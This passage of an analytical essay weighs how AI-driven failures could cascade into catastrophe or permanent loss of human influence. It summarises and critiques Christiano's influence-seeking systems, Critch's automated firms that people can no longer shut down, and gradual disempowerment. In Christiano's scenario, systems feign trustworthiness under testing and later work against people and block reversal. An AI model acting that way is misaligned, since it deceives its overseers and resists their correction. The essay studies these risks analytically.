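The evidence is weaker for the later steps between a fault and a catastrophe. Faults are common, and the 2003 blackout and the AWS outage are good evidence that they can spread and get past barriers. But harm on a world scale has come from wars and pandemics, not from technical cascades, and no disaster has permanently ended civilisation everywhere. Buldyrev's model of dependent networks explains how two systems can collapse together but, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it does not establish that the loss would be permanent.

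A cascade is harder to stop if it also damages people's ability to respond. When telephone and data networks fail, repair crews take longer to organise, and slower repairs keep the networks down for longer. A country might still have its engineers, spare parts and knowledge but be unable to bring them together.

### How shared causes change the odds

Suppose an analyst puts the chances of the five links over the next century at 90%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier links have happened. Multiplying them gives 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of the real risk.

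The multiplication is correct only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have happened. Such estimates are hard to make when the links share a cause. For example, there might be a one in ten chance that the world comes to rely very heavily on a few AI systems, and that reliance would make every link after the first more likely.

| Link | Moderate reliance (nine in ten) | Heavy reliance (one in ten) | Average |
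|---|---|---|---|
| A fault occurs | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It spreads across sectors | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Barriers fail | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| The harm becomes worldwide | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Recovery fails | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| All five | 0.0017% | 9.9% | |

The averages match the analyst's five figures, but the overall chance is now 0.9 × 0.0017% + 0.1 × 9.9%, or about 1%, which is 37 times the first answer. The analyst was wrong to use the averages for the last three links. From the second link on, each link that happens is evidence that the world is one of heavy reliance, so the next link becomes more likely. The last three figures should be about 28%, 35% and 39%, rather than 20%, 10% and 5%.

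Sienicki and Sienicki also allow for a permanent loss that needs no disaster:

chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance of not recovering) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

This formula shows why the chance of recovery is a poor measure of safety by itself. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that people recover in 90 of them. A new safeguard prevents 80 of the recoverable catastrophes and five of the ten permanent ones. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe falls from 90% to 67%, even though permanent losses fall from ten to five.

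### A single blow or a slow build-up

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. Its alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example takes place in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, attackers use insecure household devices to reach critical systems, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

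On Kasirzadeh's account, the harm a shock does depends partly on the condition of society beforehand. A long blackout might be manageable if people believe emergency broadcasts but disastrous if they assume the broadcasts are fake. If she is right, work to reduce misinformation or unemployment also lowers the risk of the worst outcomes.

The scenario's last step is doubtful. Irreversible collapse is presented as a possible outcome, but the scenario doesn't explain why the survivors could not rebuild. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents, would also be a grave emergency even for a healthy society. That is far larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh says could be enough to bring down a weakened one.

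### Automated systems that fail together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason recovery might fail. Training favours AI systems that perform well, and a system that acts to expand its own influence would perform well because people would then give it more to do. Testing might not remove such systems, since appearing trustworthy would be one of the best ways for them to gain influence.

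For years these systems would mostly do useful work. Eventually, society would depend on automation so much that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at once. Good behaviour would then no longer be the best way for the systems to keep their influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could make a few of them fail, which would worsen the original shock and cause others to fail.

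The catastrophe Christiano describes would be harder to recover from than an ordinary accident, because people would have to rebuild while capable AI systems worked against them. He also warns that good containment could hide the danger. If engineers stop every failure while it is small, there will be no medium-sized failures, which might have persuaded governments to act.

The risk of catastrophe depends largely on how often training produces influence-seeking systems. Christiano writes that he doesn't know, though he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. One reason for hope, he writes, is that developers improve their systems gradually, so they may get ones that do roughly the right thing before any are capable enough to seek influence effectively. Without influence-seeking systems, his scenario becomes a very large common-cause failure. That would still be dangerous,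 but engineers could fix or replace the equipment.

### Competition that nobody controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that a catastrophe can happen without any single system or person causing it. Some processes continue regardless of who carries out each step. If a group is walking to a restaurant and one member wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading that one person to go elsewhere can be harder than changing the whole group's plan.

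In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and people welcome the cheap goods. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers and with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way.

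In a second, much faster story, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and promise massive retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch gives one version in which the system retaliates automatically and another in which people decide to retaliate based on its false report. Keeping a person in charge would not help if that person had no other source of information and had orders to respond at once. But people sometimes doubt their instruments, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

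Critch shows why repairing or shutting down one AI system might not be enough. But the slower story requires human control to put companies at a severe competitive disadvantage. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. One grows by 20% a year, and the other spends a little on human needs and grows by 19.5%. After 50 years, the second group is still 81% as large as the first. If waiting for human approval slowed the second group's growth to 10% a year, it would end up only about 1% as large. The danger therefore depends more on how much human approval slows growth than on how much companies spend on human needs.

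Critch also assumes that governments will not stop the process, although their leaders would be among the victims. In his story, countries with stricter rules either loosen them or fall behind. Large states might accept a considerable economic loss to avoid extinction if they saw the danger in time and trusted one another to do the same.

### Losing influence without a disaster

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control while the economy prospers. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, people would still vote and shop, but governments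 and businesses would have less reason to respond to them.

Losses in one area could then cause losses in others. For instance, a government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say. In the worst one, they cannot afford land, energy or food.

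Their account describes the last term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, permanent loss without a catastrophe. The process is also a cascade in the sense used here, because each decision to replace people makes the next one harder to resist. It doesn't require a malfunction or an AI system with hostile goals.

The argument's most questionable premise is that institutions would stop serving people they no longer need. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have considerable political power in many democracies. The comparison is imperfect because today's workers expect to retire and so have their own reasons to protect pensions. But it suggests that laws and voting habits can preserve people's influence, at least for a time, after they stop being economically useful.

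In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out resistance. Jedlička argues that feedback only makes matters worse in both accounts, as if people would not organise against their own decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger labour protections might soften a shock that causes unrest elsewhere. Such differences make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

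The objection is a good one, but it slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's position, since she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also have a reply, which is that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. The historical examples show that people resist but not that they succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Resistance could also create new dangers. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists. Similarly, fear that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail.

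### How past cascades ended

The best argument against all the catastrophic versions is that past technical cascades have stayed local or ended within days, as the 2003 blackout and the 2025 AWS outage did. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and operators restored both countries' transmission grids in about 16 hours.

Some failures last longer. In early 1998 the four main cables supplying central Auckland, New Zealand, failed one after another, and the district went without normal power for about five weeks, but the rest of the country could send help. No technical cascade has yet been both worldwide and long-lasting.

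This record is reassuring about ordinary outages but less informative about rare ones. If each large outage had a 2% chance of being impossible to recover from, there would still be about a 30% chance of recovering from 60 in a row. The record also comes from a period when people could do most repairs without AI.

Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread rapidly. But trade and travel revived, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines, so it does little to show that the world would fail to recover.

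### When repair depends on what has failed

Recovery could be harder if engineers needed the failed AI to repair the damage, much as AWS staff in 2025 first had to fix some of their own tools. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but have no acceptable way to work without it.

Christiano extends this worry to a whole economy. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they may have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that people who deploy AI today often have to understand the work it will do, but AI may take over this task too. These arguments concern a possible future and are not findings about current organisations.

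Electricity and AI could also come to depend on each other. Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls. Operators begin with a few plants that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones. They use these to power nearby lines and other stations, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply.

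Suppose operators relied on AI to balance those blocks, the restart took 72 hours, and the data centre running the AI had fuel for 48. The AI would shut down two-thirds of the way through the restart unless the data centre got power or more fuel first. Kolt and colleagues warn about this kind of loop in their example of AI, water and data centres.

The evidence from real grids on recovering from a blackout is mixed. Spain restarted its grid in 2025 with help from connections to France and Morocco, which would not be available if those countries had lost power too. In February 2021 a winter storm brought the Texas grid within five minutes of total collapse. More than half of the 28 generators that Texas kept for restarting the grid after a total blackout had problems during the storm, so the cold threatened both the grid and the means of restarting it. But grid operators have restarted networks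 for decades without modern AI, and North American rules require them to keep restart plans and train for them. A loop between AI and electricity would become dangerous only if operators lost the ability to restart the grid in these ways.

Loss of skill is better documented. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but all 19 doctors were experienced and the decline took only months.

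Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In a cascade, losing the ability to recognise failures would be worse than losing manual skills, because people who misread a failure may repair the wrong thing or not act at all.

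Neither study measured how quickly the skills would return with practice. Knowledge is harder to recover once the people who had it have left. If 5% of an organisation's trained staff leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 60% of them remain after ten years but only 21% after thirty. So an organisation could pass a test of its manual fallback early on and fail it a generation later.

Together, these effects could plausibly extend an outage from days to weeks or months. A permanent failure would require much more, because people would only need to restore enough systems to grow food, supply clean water and begin rebuilding. They could start from the least affected regions.

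### Extinction, collapse and loss of influence

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes from which humanity could not recover: the death of every human, the permanent loss of the ability to sustain or rebuild civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. The number of people affected is not enough to make an event a catastrophe, since a chatbot outage could inconvenience that many people.

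A cascade could plausibly cause a disaster of that size if it cut off electricity, payments and food deliveries across several large countries for weeks. Nobody has good evidence of how likely this is.

Extinction is much less likely to result from lost services alone. People live in very different places, and some depend little on electricity or global trade. A cascade would have to set off something far more lethal, such as the war in Critch's story, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A lasting collapse would require fewer deaths, but every surviving group would still have to fail to rebuild, indefinitely. Grey and Segerie cite an earlier judgment that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

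Permanent loss of influence is the most plausible of the three because it does not require destroying anything people need to survive. The main route is the gradual one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A sudden cascade could speed up this loss if governments handed more decisions to AI to recover, or slow it down if the shock persuaded them to keep people in charge. Even after fifty years without influence, people might still regain it, so anyone predicting a permanent loss has to explain what would keep preventing that.
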